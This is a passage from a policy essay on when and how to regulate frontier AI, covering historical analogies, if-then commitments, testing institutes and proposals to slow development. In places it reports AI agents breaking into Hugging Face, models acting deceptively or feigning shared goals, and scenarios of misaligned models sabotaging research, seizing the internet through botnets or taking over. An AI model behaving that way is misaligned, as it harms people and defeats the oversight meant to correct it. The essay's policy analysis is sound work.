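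The Montreal Protocol therefore supports acting before the evidence is complete, as long as the rule is easy to tighten. It also shows the harm of delay, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades and scientists don't expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover fully until the 2060s. An agreement in 1977 would have prevented much of the damage, though it is doubtful whether enough governments would have signed one without the ozone hole.

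In May 1995, a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards, so a company that ignored its boards would have been safer. Nine months later, Congress removed this incentive not to moderate by passing Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an early rule for online platforms. Under Section 230, websites are generally not liable as publishers of what their users post, and they can remove material in good faith without losing that protection.

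Section 230 fitted the problem Congress had in mind. It also made hosting strangers' comments, reviews and videos much easier for small websites, and its defenders credit it with much of the internet's growth. But Congress passed it in 1996, eight years before Facebook existed, and couldn't have considered algorithms that choose what billions of people see. In 1997, a federal appeals court interpreted the protection broadly enough to cover a company that had been told about a harmful post. Congress didn't make its first major exception, for sex trafficking, until 2018. By then the protected companies were among the largest in the world and had a lot to lose from a change.

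Some people cite Section 230 as a success for patience, and others cite it as a mistake not to repeat. It is a poor model for the patience Dickinson recommends, because in many cases it stopped courts from adapting the law to new injuries. Congress made a lasting decision in favor of the industry before its main products existed. A federal law that blocked state AI rules or lawsuits and put nothing in their place would do much the same.

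### Limits of the comparisons

Three cases can't establish how early rules usually turn out, particularly when people remember them because they make good stories. People who favor acting early often cite tobacco, and they also cite leaded gasoline, which doctors warned about in the 1920s and the United States finally banned for road vehicles in 1996. Someone arguing for patience could cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a person to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle and remained law in some form for three decades. A fair test would need a list of technologies drawn up before anyone looked at the results, including forgotten ones that caused no trouble.

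The effect of timing is also hard to separate from other factors. The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because a small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell substitutes. If substitutes had been impossible, even a well-written treaty might have failed.

The things these rules regulated also changed unusually little. A kilogram of a given CFC destroyed about as much ozone in 1997 as in 1987, so negotiators could set a limit in kilograms and leave it in place until they wanted a stricter one. By contrast, training with 10^26 operations produces a more capable model every year, so regulators have to revise an AI rule just to keep it as strict as it was.

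Commercial competition may be the biggest difference. Under Berg's moratorium, academic scientists risked losing a discovery to a rival, but almost nobody was selling anything made with recombinant DNA. Herbert Boyer and Robert Swanson founded Genentech, one of the first companies to do so, in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. Leading AI companies already have customers and investors to lose, and some of their competitors are in countries that didn't help write the rules. They also pay for most of their own research, so no government agency could enforce similar guidelines by threatening to withdraw a grant.

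## Can governments prepare now and decide later?

The European Union and Colorado each postponed or replaced duties that no company had yet followed, and California's computing threshold now excludes some of the most capable models. But a government that waits for more certainty before starting work may not have a rule ready when it needs one. Winter and Bullock propose a middle course called radical optionality. Governments would delay heavy regulation while they hire experts, gather information about frontier models and write legal powers that they can adjust later.

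### The argument for radical optionality

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, might arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to manage it. Governments will have to oversee it to some degree because it will have military uses. Building the capacity to oversee it takes years, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

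A preview of the essay listed a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh the risks. The published list leaves it out, which makes the argument easier for pessimists to accept. But Winter and Bullock's case against strict rules still relies on something close to it, because it starts from the observation that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run.

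They think people who would leave AI to the market usually doubt, at least tacitly, that it will become very powerful. Overregulation of nuclear power plants may have caused many deaths by prolonging air pollution, but hardly anyone concludes that private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes comparably important to national security, governments will regulate it anyway, and an unprepared government is likely to do so harshly and badly. Even a company that dislikes regulation therefore has some reason to want a competent regulator.

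Their case against precaution is weaker. They point out that a ban or strict licensing could do harm, that research would continue in authoritarian states, and that powerful AI might prevent a war or pandemic. They also note that governments predict technology badly. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. These points show that strict rules might backfire, but the record of past technologies is a poor guide to AI, because their own first assumption is that AI may be unlike anything since the industrial revolution.

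The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on it. They argue that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would be worth taking. That is plausible for money, since the sums are tiny next to a national budget, but political capital is scarcer. They mention that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, so a campaign for testing capacity may use up the chance to pass something stronger.

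Most of the proposed measures are meant to gather evidence. Developers would publish some safety information and report more sensitive details privately to a federal agency. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Independent auditors would later check whether companies had adequate safety plans and followed them. Companies could share safety information without fear of antitrust suits, and allied governments could exchange test results.

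Whistleblowers need protection even when their employer has broken no law. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a model like Claude Mythos Preview to the public without warning, despite its ability to find software flaws. California's SB 53 adds protection only for employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone at an AI company who tells the government about a substantial and specific danger.

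They also want federal security standards for model weights, which agencies could make a condition of grants and contracts. If a foreign government has already stolen a model, a later decision to keep it off the market will achieve little.

### One rule, three tools

Suppose a legislature fears that an AI model could coach an amateur through making a biological weapon, but doesn't want to burden models that can't. It could write an if-then commitment, which requires a specified safeguard once a model has a specified capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through a similar case in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

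The legislature first defines the capability. In Karnofsky's example, the user has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The rule applies if the model would give that person a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10 percent. The legislature then defines the safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop users from getting that help, and must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. A developer that can't do this must not release or keep the model.

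Evaluators then have to test for the capability. They can't run the real experiment, so they might give novices harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. Suppose 6 of 40 novices, or 15 percent, succeed with the model's help. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 29 percent, so the developer can argue that the model hasn't crossed the line. With 200 novices and the same success rate, the range would narrow to about 11 to 21 percent, but the trial would take longer and cost more.

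Karnofsky addresses this with a buffer. If the legislature sets the trigger at 5 percent, the small trial is enough to apply the safeguards, but the rule will sometimes restrict a model that would never have reached 10 percent.

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on an if-then commitment, because anyone who thinks the danger is decades away expects to pay for little more than the tests. These commitments work less well for harms that build up through many small incidents, and they can't cover a danger nobody thought to name.

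The legislature can also add a sunset clause, under which the rule expires after, say, three years unless legislators renew it. A review clause is milder. It might require an agency to report after two years on what the tests found and what they cost, but the rule would stay in force regardless of the findings.

A sunset clause means that a rule's supporters must win a vote to keep it, rather than its opponents having to win one to repeal it. The 1994 US ban on assault weapons ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Some of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept extending them, and they lapsed only in 2020.

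In the two-period example from earlier, a rule that nobody could repeal cost 20. If the same rule has a sunset clause that ends it after period one, and the legislature always renews it when the technology proves harmful, the expected cost falls to 13. If the legislature never manages to renew it, the expected cost rises to 25. The sunset clause is better than permanence if the legislature has more than about a 42 percent chance of renewing a rule that is still needed.

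The imagined rule must also specify which models developers have to test. If the statute sets a threshold such as 10^26 operations, only another statute can change it. The statute could instead cover "the most capable models" and let an agency decide how to identify them. After Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26, the agency could then have proposed a new measure without waiting for a bill.

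Winter and Bullock's example is California's SB 1047, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base version had apparently cost less than $6 million. Delegation helps only with the parts of a definition that legislators hand over, though. The EU AI Act lets officials adjust a lot, but the act itself attaches duties to models instead of companies, and developers are often unsure when a modified model counts as a new one.

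An agency can also loosen a definition quietly. To prevent that, the legislature could let the agency choose the measure but forbid it from exempting the few models that score highest in independent tests. American courts may limit the agency's freedom further, since the Supreme Court has recently made it harder for Congress to delegate such decisions.

### How Anthropic's thresholds fared

Anthropic has been trying if-then commitments since September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to adopt stricter safeguards as its models crossed certain thresholds, and to pause training or deployment if those safeguards weren't ready.

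Some of this worked. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards, including filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed.

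The thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are available. Anthropic applied the safeguards in doubtful cases, as a buffer would require, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

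On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and turned some demanding security standards into recommendations for the whole industry. It argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund describe another reason, which is that declaring a model had reached a threshold would have triggered expensive duties, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added public risk reports every three to six months.

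The old promise was also less firm than many people believed. Since its second version, the policy had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, though he too would rather it did so openly.

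The February revision also removed the policy's references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal risk category. Within two months, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and hacking became the most prominent danger from frontier models. In this case, judgment worked better than the list of triggers, because the company restricted access to the model even though its policy had no cyber threshold requiring it to.

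A law would have the same measurement problem, and its list of dangers could miss the next one just as easily. But it would apply to competitors too, which would remove the main reason Anthropic gave for retreating. Anthropic can also revise its policy whenever it likes, and had reached version 3.4 by July.

### From transparency to the power to block

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei describes the position his company, Anthropic, took on legislation as preparing first and deciding later. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, the company expected serious risks but didn't know what form they would take or how to test for them. He feared that an early law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. In his experience with Anthropic's own policy, requirements that matter very little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance work. The company therefore supported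 transparency laws, which were meant to provide evidence for better-targeted rules.

By June, Amodei thought the risks were "clearly here." He now wants qualified outsiders to test powerful models for danger in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed these tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe airplane. It could use this power only for those four risks, with protections against political favoritism.

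The transparency laws had little to do with his change of mind. His main evidence is Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model in April, California's law had been in force for about three months, and those in New York and Illinois hadn't taken effect. Anthropic discovered the danger in its own model and chose to disclose it. Britain's AI Security Institute published outside evidence six days later, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The episode is better evidence for funding public testers than for passing transparency laws.

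Amodei also worries that the early steps governments are taking are "at least a year out of step" with AI. That counts against the strategy as Anthropic practiced it, because preparation is meant to let governments act quickly. Even if Congress had introduced a testing law that month and matched the pace of California's SB 53, which took about a year, the law would not take effect until around June 2027.

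Winter and Bullock could fairly answer that the United States never tried their version, which includes well-funded testers and flexible legal authority. But they would then be conceding that information alone doesn't make a legislature faster. To block a dangerous model in April 2026 under a clear legal procedure, the government would have needed a law, passed a year or two earlier, that gave it a dormant power to block models. Many people, probably including Amodei, would have called that law premature.

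Anthropic's interests fit this account fairly well. It could sell its products without binding restrictions while the risks were unclear, and it now proposes tests it is better prepared to pass than a new competitor. Using Mythos to prove that AI is dangerous also advertises Mythos. But the proposal would let the government block Anthropic's own releases, which is a large concession for an advantage over newcomers. The company also has reason to prefer a narrow, predictable power, since the Trump administration used export controls against Mythos and another of its models, Fable, in 2026.

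Amodei may still be right about the risks, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of when those risks have become visible. The British tests supported his view on hacking. He wrote only that the risks from biological weapons may follow soon.

### Who would do the testing?

| Body | Staff | Money | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing center, CAISSI | Less than a third of the British institute's | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million in 2026 from a loan | None |
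| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year, about $88 million | None |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in 2025, many of them on other work | Part of the European Commission's budget | Can demand information and test models; the Commission can order a model off the market and fine its developer |

The American center, called CAISI until recently, is part of the Commerce Department. It has some of the best technical experts in Washington, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that nobody in the government or the companies has to listen to them. The center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the administration blocked the model, and the results apparently had little influence on the decision.

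The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that by November the center had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A House bill would write the center into law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

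The British AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release. The New York Times reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and that its staff needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. In October the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

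The institute's access depends on voluntary agreements with foreign companies. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* reports that no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By mid-October, after talks with the US government and the companies, the institute was testing the latest models again. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is.

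The EU has the legal powers that the other two lack. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Winter and Bullock report that the EU struggles to hire qualified people because private companies can pay many times as much, recruitment is slow, and there is political pressure to balance staff nationalities.

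More money wouldn't solve every problem, because the science is immature. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the final result, so an agent that books the right flight passes even if it made a huge mistake along the way.

### Delay, retreat and abuse

Preparation can replace action. In August, Narayan said Britain might pass binding rules if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. That is close to an if-then commitment, but it doesn't define what would trigger the rules. In October, after AI agents had broken into several organizations, the minister announced further plans. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, objected that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable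 and no obligation on AI developers," according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

Some preparation protects people directly. Britain's vulnerability-monitoring service has helped cut the time government bodies take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, without requiring any decision about regulating AI. Winter and Bullock argue that people who want stricter rules should still support their measures, because anything much stronger has no realistic chance of passing soon. They wrote that in April, before the Hugging Face break-in and the midterm elections, so their assessment may now be too pessimistic. A government that means to act later could show this by publishing the condition that would trigger action and a date for reviewing that condition.

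People can also take a trigger less seriously as it comes closer. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines people in 2020 promising to pause development if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things, or nearly done them, and development continued. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody made those promises, but it illustrates how easily people get used to behavior that would once have alarmed them.

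Karnofsky never expected voluntary commitments to withstand commercial pressure, and wanted regulation to replace them eventually. If a statute sets the trigger and an outside evaluator decides whether a model has reached it, the developer can't change the trigger. Legislators still can, as the EU did when it postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems days before they were due to take effect, but they would have to do so in a public vote.

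The most serious objection is that a government could abuse powers it holds in reserve. Bullock concedes he can't rule this out. He and Winter reply that reporting duties and skilled testers are hard to turn against citizens, and they deliberately leave broader emergency powers off their list. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government punished an American company over a contract negotiation by misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

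The drawback of Winter and Bullock's caution is that a well-informed government with no power to stop a model would have to pass a law during an emergency. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power would fill that gap, but it would also create the danger they want to avoid. Limits like Amodei's would reduce that danger, especially if a developer could quickly challenge a suspension in court.

The American center's troubles show that even a testing body without powers is open to political pressure. Independence may also be getting harder to protect. A reader responding to Bullock's July article pointed to a June 29 Supreme Court decision that lets the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Congress could at least require the center to publish its test results, with sensitive details removed, since anyone who replaced a dismissed director would also have to comply.

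## Can development be slowed until governance catches up?

A government that prepares now and decides later still has to keep up with the pace AI companies set. Deliberate slowing would limit how fast frontier capabilities improve so that safety work and oversight can keep up. Its advocates call this "pacing the frontier."

California needed 23 months to put SB 53 into force. In that time, an ability that doubles every six months grows about 14-fold. If companies slowed this to one doubling a year, it would grow less than fourfold. Legislators would then be regulating models much closer to the ones they had studied, and safety researchers would have twice as long to examine each generation. Slowing can therefore help both people who want to wait for evidence and people who want rules soon, but a binding limit on development is itself a demanding near-term rule.

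In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Fortune (2026) reports that the plan depends on being able to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026). He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for one, because researchers couldn't have done much with the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and he thinks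 an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing now. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents. They did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that is just as misaligned could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

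Researchers will probably learn more from next year's models than from today's, so the same reasoning could justify waiting another year. Amodei's case for acting now therefore depends on his judgment that the danger is rising faster than researchers' ability to deal with it.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, with desks, badges and laptops, to check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow.
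2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, since competitors that agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The Indian Express reports that Amodei would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons. A mutual speed limit on recursive self-improvement might follow. He considers a full global pause unlikely because compliance would be hard to verify.

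### A speed limit in law

On November 30, Amodei followed with five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account, describes the first two in some detail. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. Amodei's June proposal gave it power only over releases.

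La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes three proposed principles, two of which deal directly with speed. One would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Another would let regulators stop the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless those models had matching safeguards. The third would make embedded evaluators compulsory.

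Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The rule slows a runaway process far more than a steady one. Suppose a company needs six months to build its next model, and each model then halves the time needed to build the following one. Ten models take about 12 months. If each model has to wait 75 days before helping with the next, the nine waits add about 22 months, bringing the total to almost three years. For a company that always needs six months per model, the same waits would lengthen the work by little more than a third. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

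Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, which exempts safety work and would add only about four months in the example. The company also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay is only six weeks, and Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Earlier the same month, Anthropic had released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models after promising to moderate their pace.

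Amodei also wants a federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and he doesn't want compliance with it to protect a company from lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these passages in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but doubts that the risk assessments would have much force, because a company could meet the legal requirements with a report that revealed little.

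### Four ways to slow the frontier

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have worked out more detailed rules. In July they proposed an international effort to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Their *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) describes what the United States could do alone. They wrote it in about a week, in response to the employees' letter, and call the proposals tentative.

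| Option | Example | What auditors would check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | That nobody is training or improving frontier models | Companies can prepare data and better methods for when it ends |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its computing power | Most of the added time comes while models are still fairly weak |
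| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help | Which models work on AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | At most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month | The company's models, plans and safeguards | Assessors can be wrong, biased or under pressure |

The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest measure and move toward the risk cap, choosing only one of the two middle options. A pause could begin with almost no preparation, but it would stop most safety research that needs a lot of computing power.

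Minimum shares would leave only 5 percent of computing power for making models more capable. Companies could try to pass off capability research as safety research, and regulators would struggle to tell the difference. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then fund it alone but share the benefits with its competitors. However, a company might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

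The nine-month lag resembles Amodei's waiting period but is at least three times as long. It would let the public see a model before that model helped build its successor. It would also delay the point at which a misaligned model could sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be fast have less reason to oppose the lag, because if they are right, a nine-month-old model will be nearly as useful as a new one.

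Under the risk cap, independent assessors with full access to a company would estimate the danger from its plans for the coming period. A company could then go faster by making its models safer, which the other rules don't reward. The AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if development goes at full speed, and at about 40 percent if the United States slows as much as it can while staying ahead of China. With three leading companies, that comes to roughly 1 percent a month for each. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

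They are confident that strict limits should apply by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which team members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would help today. Slowing now might use up time that would be more valuable later. But if a government waits for the milestone, more dangerous capabilities may arrive before everyone agrees that AI has reached it. All of them support trying milder limits now, such as a rule that 5 to 20 percent of computing power go to safety, so that auditors and officials can learn how to enforce them.

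### What would the extra time buy?

These rules do little good unless safety researchers use the time well. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan models a company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, customers get 45 percent, capability research 50 percent and safety research 5 percent, and the company's total computing power doubles every six months.

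Some of the danger in the model accrues with time, because a powerful model has more chances to do harm the longer people run it. The rest accrues with each advance, because nobody fully knows the properties of a stronger model before training it. Safety knowledge reduces both. The hazard, or rate of danger per month, is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the danger from running the current model for a month, *k* is the danger from each unit of progress, *v* is the amount of progress per month, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge.

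A slower company makes the same advances but spends longer at each level of capability. The danger from the advances therefore stays the same, but the danger that accumulates over time grows, and only additional safety knowledge can offset that increase. If safety research achieves nothing, Gan finds that minimum shares of computing power would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a long lag on the models used for research would raise it by 16.8 points.

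Advocates of slowing usually want to limit both risk and delay, since a rival could take the lead if the delay lasted too long. In Gan's scenario, the three leading companies together may create a hazard of at most 4.9 percent a month, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would create a hazard about 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If they had all the computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, so they would need at least 17 months. They have at most 30 months, 18 of full-speed development plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both limits.

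Gan also finds a policy that can meet them. The company uses all its computing power for safety research for a year. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat the original capability program with 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 and put the rest into safety. This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value of their services over five years.

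These numbers, like those in Gan's racing model, start from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan assumes that a month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. He derives that figure from another of the group's judgments, that a year's pause would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The large benefit of delay is therefore partly an assumption. If half of what researchers learn early stops being useful as models advance, the policy works only when safety research is more productive than assumed in the scenario.

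In the model, computing power also keeps doubling whatever the company does. A real company with no customers for two and a half years would have trouble paying for that. Gan's policies that take less value from customers are more plausible. At the assumed productivity, a company could work solely on safety for just 7.5 months and then resume serving some customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year value, and the probability of catastrophe would again be 8 percent.

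A company can also take computing power from customers for more safety work, without slowing capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that doing so, mostly early on, would reduce the risk from 75 to 51 percent. Customers would lose about two months' worth of services. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent, it would fall to 14 percent. This doesn't give a rival time to catch up, but hardly anyone would accept a 51 percent risk.

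### The cost of delay in lives

Gan counts lost services but not the people who might die before better AI could save them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to answer the timing question from their point of view. He takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts the interests of people who exist now and leaves out those who might be born later.

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, if it went well, could cure aging and raise people's average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase expected lifespan as long as the probability of killing everyone, *x*, was below about 97 percent, the point at which (1 − *x*) × 1,400 equals 40. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

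That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If safety work reduces the risk over time, it can be better to wait. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to launch at once if safety work cuts the remaining risk by 1 percent a year, because waiting reduces the risk so little. At 10 percent a year, the best delay is about eight months, and at 50 percent it is about two and a half years. At 90 percent it falls to 15 months, because researchers soon remove most of the danger.

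Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI) but before they deploy it fully. Researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with safety work. He expects that work to progress very rapidly for weeks or months, fast for perhaps another year, and much more slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to build AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

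Gan's model gives limited support for a late pause. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of early knowledge fades, a 12-month pause works best if it begins about nine months into the 18-month takeoff. That leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. If early knowledge stays useful, pausing at the start is best and leaves a 15 percent risk. A pause begun in the last month or two does more harm than good, because the current model is already very dangerous and there are few advances left that a pause could make safer. A late pause also can't undo an earlier breach of the risk ceiling.

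The strongest objection to Bostrom's paper is to its premise, the person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people alive today. Most of these people want their children and grandchildren to live, and many care whether humanity continues at all, so their preferences go beyond their own years of life. Bostrom's calculation also leaves out outcomes worse than extinction, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI, and gives little weight to the possibility that other medical research will extend lives. He does not present the person-affecting view as the whole of ethics. His earlier work from an impersonal perspective, which includes future generations, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

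His formula also overstates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. On a simple count of lives, a year's delay is worth it if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts that risk at 5 percent should accept the delay if it removes a fifth of the danger, even if they care only about people alive today.

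Bostrom warns that a real pause could easily go wrong. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Work might move to military programs or less careful countries. Companies could also accumulate chips and better algorithms during the pause, then advance much faster when it ends. He worries less about a leading company using up its lead to work on safety, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

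### Rivals and verification

Chinese competition limits how long the United States could slow down alone. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind. It thinks they would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Slowing American development would therefore slow Chinese development too. It would also give American companies time to improve their security, so that China couldn't steal a powerful model soon after they built it. If China came close to overtaking them, American companies could speed up again.

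This is a good answer to the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead, but it means the United States could gain only about a year. California, New York and Illinois all need more than a year to bring a frontier AI bill fully into effect. A slowdown that began today would probably end before a comparable federal law took effect. A slowdown would achieve much more if Congress had already passed the law, or if auditors only needed time to finish tests they had already designed.

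Amodei wants to widen America's lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. He argues that a wider gap over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits. Anthropic has written that China's AI labs have talent but are held back by a shortage of computing power, so the restrictions may well work. But they also give China less reason to cooperate, and three to five years is too long to wait for someone who fears a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months.

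An international agreement could gain years instead of months, if each country could check that the others were complying. Rodriguez and Cox, describing the plan for a verified US–China deal, report that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centers that governments could declare to one another. Monitoring equipment would initially cost several billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. A secret project using smuggled chips would have too little computing power to keep pace.

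But it is easier to find a data center than to know what its chips are doing. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from serving customers, and possibly capability research from safety research. Mowshowitz says that even leading American developers, which have let evaluators in, haven't given them the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Chinese and American companies would have much stronger reasons to hide things from each other's inspectors.

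### Who should set the pace?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture," in which established companies shape rules to keep out new ones. He also said that AI companies could face huge product-liability claims after a damaging cyberattack, so their interest in slowing down is partly self-interested. He wrote that a company that finds its unreleased models too frightening can slow down without anyone's permission (quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

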